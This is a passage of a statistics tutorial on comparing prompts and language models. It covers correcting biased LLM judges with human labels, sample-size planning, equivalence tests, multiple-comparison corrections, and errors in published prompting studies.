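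The Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two groups, gives p = 0.00019 on the judges' scores. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. But trained raters also graded all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. Correcting for the judges' errors with the 120 human-graded essays gives p = 0.31.

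Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays for human grading. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judges would usually have looked trustworthy. The corrected test was significant in 5% of the samples. The uncorrected finding appeared every time because the judges' scores never changed. These results come from one set of judges and essays, so they don't establish a general false positive rate.

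Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a second example, with synthetic data, a student adds style rules to a prompt to make the answers plainer and shorter, which raises their true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and over 60 items it scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one. The judge's agreement with human grades still looks high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. After a correction based on 15 items graded by hand under both prompts, the new prompt leads by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

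### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

The correction in both examples is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For two prompts, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores every answer under both prompts.
2. The researcher draws a random subset of items, and people grade both answers to each of them without knowing which prompt produced which.
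3. On this subset, the researcher compares the judge's average gain with the human one. The difference estimates the judge's error.
4. The researcher subtracts that error from the judge's average gain on the other items, and includes the uncertainty of both averages in the standard error.

Suppose the judge's scores show an average gain of 0.40 grades for B on 450 unlabelled items. On 50 labelled items, the judge's scores show a gain of 0.45 while human scores show 0.15, so the judge overstates B's gain by 0.30. Subtracting this from 0.40 gives a corrected gain of 0.10. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this kind of correction is unbiased for any number of labelled and unlabelled items.

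A poor judge can add more noise than information, so a later version of the method gives its scores a weight λ:

corrected gain = H + λ(J_rest − J_lab)

H is the average gain on the labelled items in the human grades, J_lab is the average gain on the same items in the judge's scores, and J_rest is the judge's average gain on the other items. If the labelled items are chosen at random, J_rest and J_lab have the same expected value, so the term in brackets averages zero however biased the judge is. The term reduces the variance because it reflects whether the labelled items happened to be unusually favourable to B. With λ = 1, the formula gives the plain correction above, and with λ = 0, it uses only the human grades.

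Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best weight for comparing two systems on the same items. With n labelled and u unlabelled items, it is

λ = Cov(human difference, judge difference) / [(1 + n/u) × Var(judge difference)]

If human and judge differences each have a standard deviation of 1 and their squared correlation is 0.4, the best weight in the example is 0.57.

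| Method | Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 500 items | 0.41 | 0.045 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Humans only, 50 items | 0.15 | 0.141 | −0.13 to 0.43 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.130 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.113 | −0.10 to 0.34 |

The judge-only interval is by far the narrowest, but it is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A researcher who subtracted the 0.30 and then ran an ordinary test on all 500 adjusted scores would also be overconfident, because the 0.30 is estimated from only 50 items.

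### Restating the signed-rank test

This correction relies on averages that mean the same thing in the labelled subset as in the full data. It doesn't work for rank sums, because a rank depends on how many items are ranked. A 2-grade gain might have rank 40 among 50 labelled items and rank 400 among all 500.

Arawjo therefore restates the test in terms of Walsh averages, the averages of pairs of differences that W+ counts. The new quantity is 0.5 less than the probability that two randomly drawn paired differences have a positive average, with an average of exactly zero counting as half. It means the same thing for 50 items as for 500. In the eight-item data, 35 of the 36 Walsh averages are positive, so the estimate is 35/36 − 0.5 = 0.47. The researcher calculates this quantity from the human differences and from both sets of judge differences, then combines the three values with the formula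 used for the mean gain. Doubling the result gives a corrected matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation.

In simulations with random labelling, the ordinary signed-rank test on raw judge scores had an average false positive rate of 15.6%, compared with 4.4% for the corrected test. With real judges the rates were 85.5% and 4.3%, but this check was deliberately harsh because a different judge scored each side of the comparison. The corrected signed-rank test had 33% power to detect a true gain of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 15% using the human labels alone. The corrected paired t-test had 48% power, compared with 23% using the human labels alone, and a false positive rate of 5.3%.

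The correction deals with the judge's bias but not with skewed differences. The null hypothesis is now only that the pseudomedian is zero, but the standard error still comes partly from randomly flipping the signs of the human differences, which is justified when those differences are symmetric. The test can therefore still favor the prompt with the lower mean, as in the earlier 20-item example.

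### How many labels is a judge worth?

With n labelled items out of N in total, the best-weighted correction is as precise as human grades alone on this many items:

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With 50 labels, 500 items and ρ² = 0.4, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.56, so 50 labels are as informative as about 78 would be without the judge.

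| ρ² | 50 labels, 500 items | 50 labels, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 78 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 109 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 179 | 250 |

Even unlimited judge scores at ρ² = 0.4 would add only five more effective labels. A better judge or more human grading would help much more. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Agreement therefore helps predict how much a judge will save after correction, but it is a poor guide to whether correction is needed.

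For a paired comparison, ρ must be calculated from the paired differences, not the scores themselves. A judge can match human scores closely because it can tell easy items from hard ones, and still be unable to tell which of two answers to the same item is better. For the signed-rank test, ρ also has to reflect how each difference ranks among the others, which makes it close to a rank correlation when the true gain is small. As the true gain grows, this correlation falls, and the formula becomes an upper limit.

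### What the correction depends on

The researcher must choose the labelled items at random. If people grade only the answers that look suspicious, the judge's error on those items may differ from its error on the rest. When Arawjo simulated such selective labelling, the corrected signed-rank test's false positive rate still averaged 4.7%, but it reached 18% in the worst scenario.

The labelled items must also not be used to design the judge. If a researcher reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's instructions to fix them, the judge will make fewer errors on those items than on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

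With very few labels, the estimate of λ is unstable, and the corrected result can be worse than using the human grades alone. Arawjo's evalstats package reports no corrected statistics below 15 labels per condition, and he recommends at least 30. If the judge agrees perfectly with the human grades on a small sample, the method treats the judge as free of error. To avoid this, he suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled set, with the judge's score set one step too high on one and one step too low on the other.

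The method also treats human grades as correct. If the human raters prefer longer answers too, the correction will keep that preference. Gao and colleagues likewise leave disagreement between raters out of their calculations. Averaging several raters' grades reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias the raters share.

### Other tests and corrections

Gao and colleagues developed a different corrected test at about the same time, and their results support the case against using raw judge scores. They resampled six machine-translation datasets that had human scores. With one LLM judge, the 95% intervals based on the judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

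Their test extends the permutation test of the mean. In their simulations, the usual normal approximation could produce too many false positives when there were few labels, while the permutation test was more reliable. It assumes that human and judge differences are jointly symmetric, so it also has the symmetry problem.

For right-or-wrong scores, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for two error rates. Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge reports

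p = 0.3(1 − θ) + 0.9θ = 0.3 + 0.6θ

and solving for θ gives (p − 0.3)/0.6. A true rise from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 66% to 72%, so this judge understates the gain. But suppose B's longer answers lead it to accept 40% of B's wrong answers. Two prompts with a true accuracy of 60% would then appear to score 66% and 70%. A researcher who compares prompts therefore has to estimate the error rates separately for each one.

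This approach can help when the labelled answers come from an easier or harder benchmark. The judge's average error is 0.3 − 0.4θ, or +6 points at 60% accuracy and −2 points at 80%, so subtracting the average error measured on another benchmark could make the result worse. The two error rates may differ less between benchmarks, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use such estimated error rates to test whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit.

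Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead test whether a language model can replace human annotators. They tried six models on ten datasets and concluded that it sometimes can. Arawjo rejects skipping the correction on such evidence, however closely the model agrees with the annotators. His position is safer for comparing prompts, because a judge could match a typical annotator across all answers and still favour the style that one prompt produces.

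## How many questions are needed, and what changes when many prompts are tried?

Before running a comparison, a researcher can calculate how many items it will need. The calculation starts from the smallest gain worth detecting and the power, which is the probability that the test detects a gain of that size if it exists. Researchers conventionally aim for a power of 80%.

### From a target gain to a number of items

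A test of the mean gain divides the observed gain by its standard error to get z, and the result is significant at the two-sided 5% level when z is beyond 1.96. Suppose the true gain is δ and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ. Over many random samples of N items, z then averages δ√N/σ and has a standard deviation of 1. For z to exceed 1.96 in 80% of samples, its average has to be 0.84 higher than that, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting δ√N/σ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 and solving for N gives

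N = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ]²

Halving the gain to be detected therefore quadruples the number of items needed. With N items, the smallest gain a benchmark can detect with 80% power is δ = 2.80σ/√N.

Kotawala works through an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of right-or-wrong scores. The variances are 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and twice the covariance is 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.140. Subtracting this from the sum of the variances gives σ² = 0.327, and N is 1,028 items.

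A correlation is hard to guess in advance, but a small pilot run will show what share of answers change between right and wrong when the prompt changes. For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is that share minus δ². In Kotawala's example, about 33% of answers change. The table gives the approximate number of items needed for 80% power.

| Share of answers that change | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points |
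|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,880 | 930 |

A benchmark of 200 items has 80% power to detect a 5-point gain only if prompt B changes almost 6% of the answers from wrong to right and fewer than 1% from right to wrong.

To check the formula on real data, Kotawala took three pairs of models from the leaderboard, drew 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size and ran McNemar's test on each. The power was between 80% and 83%. Of the 40 leaderboard comparisons, all seven with a gap of 2 points or less had too few items, and so did four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. Every comparison with a larger gap had enough.

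Without pairing, each prompt in the example would need its own set of about 1,468 items. Pairing reduces the number of items needed per prompt by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. In the leaderboard comparisons, the median reduction was 2.15-fold, and the middle half ranged from 1.6-fold to 2.75-fold.

A common shortcut for estimating this saving is to multiply the sample size from a calculator for unpaired accuracies by 1 − ρ, but this can give too small a number. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all give 736 for the example, which the shortcut reduces to 515, half the correct number. With 515 items, a study would have a power of about 51%. The result is too small because 736 accounts for the variance of only one prompt's scores, while a paired difference contains the variance of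 both. The Python library statsmodels returns 1,471, which the shortcut turns into a nearly correct 1,030. The two-proportion function in pwr should also return 1,471, since its formula accounts for both groups. The figure of 736 is correct for comparing one accuracy with a fixed value. It is safer to calculate σ from the paired differences and use the formula above.

Researchers should put the smallest gain that matters into the formula, not the gain they observed. Power calculated from the observed gain adds no information beyond the p-value. With the observed gain in the formula, a result with p = 0.05 always has (1.96/2.80)² = 49% of the required items, so the HellaSwag pair, with p = 0.049, had about half. If the true gain equalled the observed one, a new benchmark of the same size would give a significant result only about half of the time.

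### What 164 programming problems can detect

The table gives Wang's full HumanEval estimates for two models that each solve about half of the problems. The last column, added here, is the unrounded standard error multiplied by 2.80.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
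| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Pairing and averaging help much more together than separately, because each removes a different source of noise. Even with both, 164 problems are too few to reliably detect a gain of 1 or 2 points.

Wang's rule of thumb for planning is that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N). This rule comes from comparisons between models, so it probably overestimates the standard error for two similar prompts on one model.

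*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two older results. In an example by Miller, sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. In 2020, Card and colleagues found that many test sets in GLUE, once a leading language benchmark, were too small to detect the improvements researchers reported on them.

### Planning for the signed-rank test

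The formula above is for the mean gain. Power for the signed-rank test depends instead on p, the probability that two randomly drawn paired differences have a positive average. A simple approximation by the statistician Gottfried Noether is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [3(p − 0.5)²]

If the differences follow a normal curve and the gain is 0.2 standard deviations, p is 0.611 and N is 211, compared with 197 from the formula for the mean. The R function *signedrank* calculates N from p.

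*Power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (Shieh, Jan and Randles, 2007) compared Noether's formula with a more exact one that uses the true variance of W+ when there is a gain. In simulations with 10,000 data sets per setting, the more exact method predicted the power to within about 3 percentage points. Noether's formula was accurate for gains of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations but overestimated the number of items needed when the gain was large. The table shows the more exact sample sizes for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, alongside those from the formula for the mean.

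| Gain, in standard deviations of the differences | Uniform | Normal | Double-exponential | Formula for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 653 | 649 | 419 | 619 |
| 0.2 | 172 | 164 | 109 | 155 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 42 | 31 | 39 |

For most graded benchmarks, the sample size formula for the mean, plus 5 to 10%, gives enough items. If the paired differences in a judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the smallest gain that matters is 0.1, the formula gives 503 items, so 550 would be a reasonable plan.

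These sample sizes assume symmetric differences without ties, but rubric grades produce many ties. A researcher can estimate power more directly from a pilot run of 50 or 100 items by drawing N of its differences at random with replacement, running the signed-rank test with the intended rule for zeros, and repeating this a thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power for a gain like the one in the pilot. To estimate power for a different gain, it is better to change how often gains and losses occur than to add a constant to the differences, which would remove the ties. Small pilots give poor estimates of σ, so it makes sense to add a margin to any of these sample sizes.

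### A non-significant result does not show equality

Suppose that on 200 questions, prompt B corrects 10 of prompt A's wrong answers but gets 9 wrong that A got right. The exact McNemar p-value is 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the 95% interval for the accuracy gain runs from about −3.8 to +4.8 percentage points, so B could be several points better or worse.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) tested whether a disambiguation step changed the scores of a system that stores memories for language models. On 172 items, the average score changed by 0.009, with a signed-rank p-value of 0.73. The smallest change the study could detect with 80% power was about 0.033, so it would have needed 10 to 15 times as many items to detect a true change of 0.009. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

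An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026) tested three judges from one vendor and reported that prompt wording had no meaningful effect on factuality judgements. That result did not hold with 24 judges, where only four of the estimates fell within the range the study had defined as negligible.

To show that two prompts are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin m, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The usual method, TOST, consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +m and one against −m. Researchers conclude that the prompts are equivalent within this margin if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, both are significant exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

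With 10 fixes and 9 breaks on 200 questions, the 90% interval runs from −3.1 to +4.1 points. This shows equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. With 100 fixes and 90 breaks on 2,000 questions, the interval runs from −0.6 to +1.6, which shows equivalence within 2 points as well. If two prompts are truly equal and about 9.5% of answers change, a study needs about 2,030 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. A small study can therefore easily find no difference without having enough questions to establish equivalence. For this reason, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models are as good as the originals, specified in advance that a non-significant difference would not count as equivalence.

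A difference can be both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 paired items per model. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, the largest being 4.8 points, but all 12 models were equivalent across the two languages within 10 points. That margin fitted the benchmark's difficulty bands, but it would be far too wide for most comparisons of prompts, since many useful gains are smaller.

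*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested equivalence on 635 items, with a margin of 5 points fixed beforehand. One pipeline built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 showed equivalence only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper calls the result near-parity. Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference, because the confidence interval may be too wide.

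Graded scores need a margin in grades or points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Rater disagreement is a weak justification because it mostly averages out over many items, while an average loss of 3 points could still matter to users. It is better to base the margin on what would be gained and lost by switching prompts. Researchers who use the signed-rank test can check equivalence with the test's 90% confidence interval for the gain, provided the differences are roughly symmetric.

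### Forty configurations and 780 comparisons

Arawjo describes a developer who has to choose among eight models and five prompts using 30 items. There are 8 × 5 = 40 configurations and 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs. If all 40 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce up to 39 false positives on average.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Bonferroni's correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction goes through the p-values from smallest to largest. If a researcher tests five new prompts against an existing one, Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

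| Prompt | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Significant | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.0100 | yes |
| F | 0.011 | 0.010 | no | 0.0125 | yes |
| B | 0.015 | 0.010 | no | 0.0167 | yes |
| E | 0.030 | 0.010 | no | 0.0250 | no |
| D | 0.040 | 0.010 | no | not tested | no |

All five p-values are below 0.05, but only one is significant under Bonferroni and three under Holm. Prompt D is not significant under Holm, even though its p-value of 0.040 is below the last threshold of 0.05, because the procedure had already stopped at prompt E.

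Holm's more generous thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose k of the prompts are no different from the existing one. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, including this one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. So a false positive requires one of the k p-values to be below 0.05/k, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm detects every difference that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

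Either correction raises the number of items needed. For 40 comparisons, Bonferroni raises the critical z from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplies the required number of items by 2.11. In Kotawala's leaderboard data, this increased the number of comparisons with too few items from 11 to 14. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calculates that with 100 pairs of scores, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations under the strictest Holm threshold for comparing all pairs of 37 models. Detecting an effect of 0.28 at that threshold would take almost three times as many items.

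Corrections also raise the number of pairs needed, because the smallest p-value the signed-rank test can produce is 2/2^n for n pairs. With nine comparisons, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0056. Eight pairs, one per benchmark, can't give a p-value below 0.0078, so no result can be significant with fewer than nine benchmarks, even if one prompt wins on all of them. Holm's correction doesn't help, since its first threshold is the same. With 780 comparisons, the minimum is 15 benchmarks.

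Running fewer tests often helps more. Comparing the five prompts only within each model takes 80 tests instead of 780. If the developer wants to know which prompt works best on average across these eight models, averaging each item's scores over the models leaves ten tests. The developer has to choose the set of tests before seeing the p-values, because otherwise they could pick the set in which a favourite result stays significant.

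Repeatedly checking the same comparison is also a form of multiple testing. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches of items, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, has a false positive rate of about 14%. Some methods allow checking at any time, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they required 2.15 times as many items.

### The Friedman test and corrections for pairs

Some researchers begin with the Friedman test, which asks whether any of several prompts differ. It ranks the prompts on each item or benchmark and compares their average ranks. With k prompts and n benchmarks, the average ranks should all be close to (k + 1)/2 if the prompts are equally good. The test statistic is

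12n/[k(k + 1)] × the sum of (average rank − (k + 1)/2)²

Suppose three prompts have average ranks of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 on ten benchmarks. The squared deviations from the mean rank of 2 add up to 0.72, and the Friedman statistic is 7.2. A chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.027, so at least one prompt probably ranks differently from the others.

A significant Friedman test does not show which prompts differ, and it does not make uncorrected pairwise tests safe. If nine prompts are equally good and a tenth is much worse, the Friedman test will nearly always be significant because of the tenth. A researcher who then tests the 36 pairs among the other nine without correction could find false differences. Holm's correction controls the error rate without a Friedman test first. The Friedman test also ranks scores only within each item and does not use the size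 of the differences, so with two prompts it reduces to the sign test, not the signed-rank test.

Arawjo compared eleven strategies for handling multiple comparisons in simulations with 3 to 20 conditions and 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means the share of simulations in which the truly best condition differed significantly from every other one. The results are for grades from 1 to 5.

| Correction | Family-wise error rate | Power |
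|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.029 | 0.382 |
| Holm | 0.029 | 0.394 |
| Shaffer | 0.029 | 0.405 |
| Romano-Wolf | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| Friedman with Nemenyi's follow-up test | 0.006 | 0.319 |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by accounting for which null hypotheses can be true together. If prompts A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. So once one of the three pairs is significant, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true, and the next threshold is 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.05/2.

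Romano and Wolf's procedure accounts for the correlation between tests that share items. It repeatedly resamples whole items, records the largest test statistic that chance produces across all pairs, and uses these values to set the threshold. It calculates its own p-values, so it replaces the signed-rank test rather than correcting its results.

The evalstats package uses Romano-Wolf with 30 or more items and Shaffer with fewer. It also recommends Shaffer when a paper has to report pairwise signed-rank or McNemar p-values, or when any condition has fewer than five right or five wrong answers. On real right-or-wrong data with ten items, Romano-Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8%. Nemenyi's test, which was common in older machine-learning papers, is much too cautious for such data. Its power in the synthetic simulations was 0.078, compared with 0.219 for Holm. The other methods differ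 little. Holm has about one percentage point less power than Shaffer but is easier to explain and check by hand.

### The best of ten prompts looks better than it is

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives, but they do not correct the winning prompt's score, which tends to be too high because the prompt won partly by luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 3.1 points better than it is.

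| Equally good prompts tried | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

(When all prompts answer the same items, part of the error is common to all of them. Only the part that differs between prompts affects which one wins.)

Real prompts differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

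overstatement = (1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores across prompts, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten prompts. If the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2 points, then s is 2.83 and h² is 0.5. The winner appears to be 4.4 points better than the average prompt, but its true advantage is only about 2.2 points. It is still probably better than a prompt picked at random.

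Accepting only apparent improvements has a similar effect even with a single candidate. If a new prompt is truly 2 points worse and the standard error is 2 points, it will look better 16% of the time. The same paper shows that in those cases the prompt's score overstates its true quality by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or about 3 points. An automatic system that keeps every edit that raises the score can therefore accumulate harmful edits while its measured accuracy rises.

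Testing the winning prompt on the same items used to choose it makes a false positive more likely. If ten prompts have independent results and none is a real improvement, the chance that at least one is significantly better at the usual two-sided 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. A Bonferroni correction for all ten would fix the error rate, if the researcher counts the prompts that were tried and discarded, but it wouldn't make the reported gain more accurate. If each gain has a standard error of 2 points, only gains above 5.6 points would be significant after the correction, so every false positive would look like a large improvement.

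Scoring the winning prompt on new questions removes the bias, because chance results on those questions did not affect which prompt was chosen. The new score is as likely to be too high as too low. Machine-learning researchers usually separate data to avoid testing a model on examples it has learned. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the separation is still necessary when nobody trains the model, since selecting a prompt is enough to bias its score.

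*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of a reported score: showing which prompt did best on the items tested, and estimating how well a prompt would do on new items if someone repeated the whole search. Its method, SIREN, is applied after the search has finished, using a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of items. It splits the pool many times, each time using one part to determine how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure performance. In experiments on MMLU-Pro with 11 open-weight models, reporting the winner's score from the search could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

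SIREN uses the items efficiently, but its main setting estimates roughly the average score of the shortlisted prompts, while most developers want the score of the best one. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so a prompt that scores 0.70 gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 0.65. A developer who will deploy only the top prompt can learn more from a single split, choosing the prompt on one part of the items and testing it on the other.

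The earlier sample-size table can guide the split. If about 20% of answers change and the smallest gain that matters is 5 points, the final test needs about 620 fresh items. A benchmark of 1,000 items would leave 380 for choosing a prompt, where the standard error of a difference between two prompts is about 2.3 points. The researcher may well pick the second-best prompt, but the final test will measure that prompt's gain without bias and with only one comparison. If the researcher revises the prompt after a disappointing result, those 620 items are no longer fresh.

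## How have prompting studies used these statistics, and what went wrong?

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare results, so papers that report a signed-rank test or Cliff's delta are among the more careful ones. Six such papers, from 2025 and 2026, publish enough numbers to check what their tests support. They can show how errors arise, but because they are not a random sample, they can't show how common those errors are.

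### A highly significant difference of 0.04 grades

Many users tell a model to answer as an expert, such as a cardiologist or an economist. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested whether this improves the answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions: no role, a generic expert role, a specific role chosen by text similarity, and a role that a second model picked from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with the condition hidden.

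The average grades were 4.390 with no role, 4.382 with the picked role, 4.373 with the generic role and 4.349 with the role chosen by similarity. The Friedman test gave p = 7.34 × 10⁻⁷, although the largest gap is only 0.041 grades. Xiao and colleagues report that every value of Cohen's d was below 0.12 and describe the differences as small. Kendall's W, another effect size, is also small at 0.009. It is 1 if every question ranks the conditions in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common, and is calculated by dividing the Friedman statistic of 31.30 by n(k − 1), here 1,140 × 3.

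Two differences were significant in pairwise signed-rank tests with Holm's correction, and both involved the role chosen by similarity. It scored 0.041 grades below no role (p = 0.0056) and 0.033 below the picked role (p = 0.0048), so the smaller difference had the smaller p-value. Both results are less certain than they look because the benchmark has an average of 30 questions for each of its 38 roles, and scores on questions about the same role may be correlated. An intraclass correlation of just 0.05 would give a design effect of 2.45, which would raise both p-values above 0.05 after a correction for six comparisons.

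The average also hides larger changes that nearly cancel out:

| Quality | No role | Picked role | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.952 | 3.911 | −0.041 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 | −0.346 |

The plain mean of these six grades is 4.33 in both columns. The published averages are slightly higher and put the no-role condition ahead, perhaps because the judge did not grade every quality on every question. The ranking therefore depends on how the researcher weights the qualities. It also depends on the type of question, since the picked role led by 0.027 points on the 850 questions that asked for advice and trailed by 0.116 on the 284 that asked for an explanation.

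Xiao and colleagues conclude that roles mostly change the character of an answer rather than its overall quality, and their results support this better than a claim that any one condition is best. They also warn that the judge may give higher scores to answers that are long or use professional terms. Role prompts made the answers longer, so some of the gain in depth (d = 0.54) could come from this bias, and the study can't correct for it without human grades.

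### A significant result in the wrong direction

A p-value from a two-sided test does not show which method did better. This matters in *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions in ten languages other than English. A model can either reason in the original language or translate the question into English first. The researchers trained two small classifiers, one based on decision trees (XGBoost) and one a neural network (MLP), to choose between the two answers. They compared each classifier with always translating and with never translating.

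Each pair in their signed-rank test consists of two accuracies for one language on one data set. The published tables contain 28 such pairs for each model. The paper reports p-values below 0.05 for both classifiers against both fixed strategies, and presents them as evidence that learning to choose works. For the model DeepSeek-v3.1, counting the wins and losses against always translating gives a different picture:

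| Classifier | Wins | Ties | Losses | Mean gain, in points | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 22 | 3 | 3 | +0.4 | 0.0009 |
| Neural network | 10 | 1 | 17 | −0.7 | 0.037 |

The neural network classifier did worse than translating everything. Its largest loss was on Korean questions from the benchmark Global-MMLU, where it scored 76.9% and translation scored 84.8%. The signed-rank test on the published, rounded accuracies gives W+ = 104 and W− = 274, with p = 0.04 in favour of translation. The published p-value of 0.037 is therefore almost certainly evidence against the classifier.

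The error is easy to make because Wu and colleagues define the test statistic as the smaller of the two rank sums, which is the same whichever method wins. They report no effect size with the test. A matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation would have been −0.45, and the minus sign would have clearly shown the direction of the difference. On their other model, Llama-3.3-70B, the neural network did beat translation in most pairs.

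The decision trees have the opposite problem, a real but small gain. On DeepSeek they raised the average accuracy on the five data sets by 0.2 to 0.6 points over translation. The system has to generate both answers to every question before choosing one, which is described in the paper as a drawback. Gains were larger on Llama, reaching 4.6 points on MMLU-ProX, but on XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning, the trees scored a point below translation. The paper applied no correction for its eight tests, though all eight would have remained significant under Holm's correction, including the one in which the trees did worse.

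### Twelve pairs from four articles

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) has the most convincing statistics for any prompt, but it used the fewest texts of these studies. Lai and Li had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese. They tested four prompts: a bare request, one that gave the model the role of an expert translator, one that described the article's context, and a "brief" that combined role, context, audience and purpose. They wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations.

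Two professional translators marked the errors in each translation and agreed on a single record. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 points per error, depending on severity. Translations produced with the brief averaged 8.66 points, compared with 7.84 for the bare request. Most of this gain came from a drop in major style errors, from 2.0 to 0.5 per translation.

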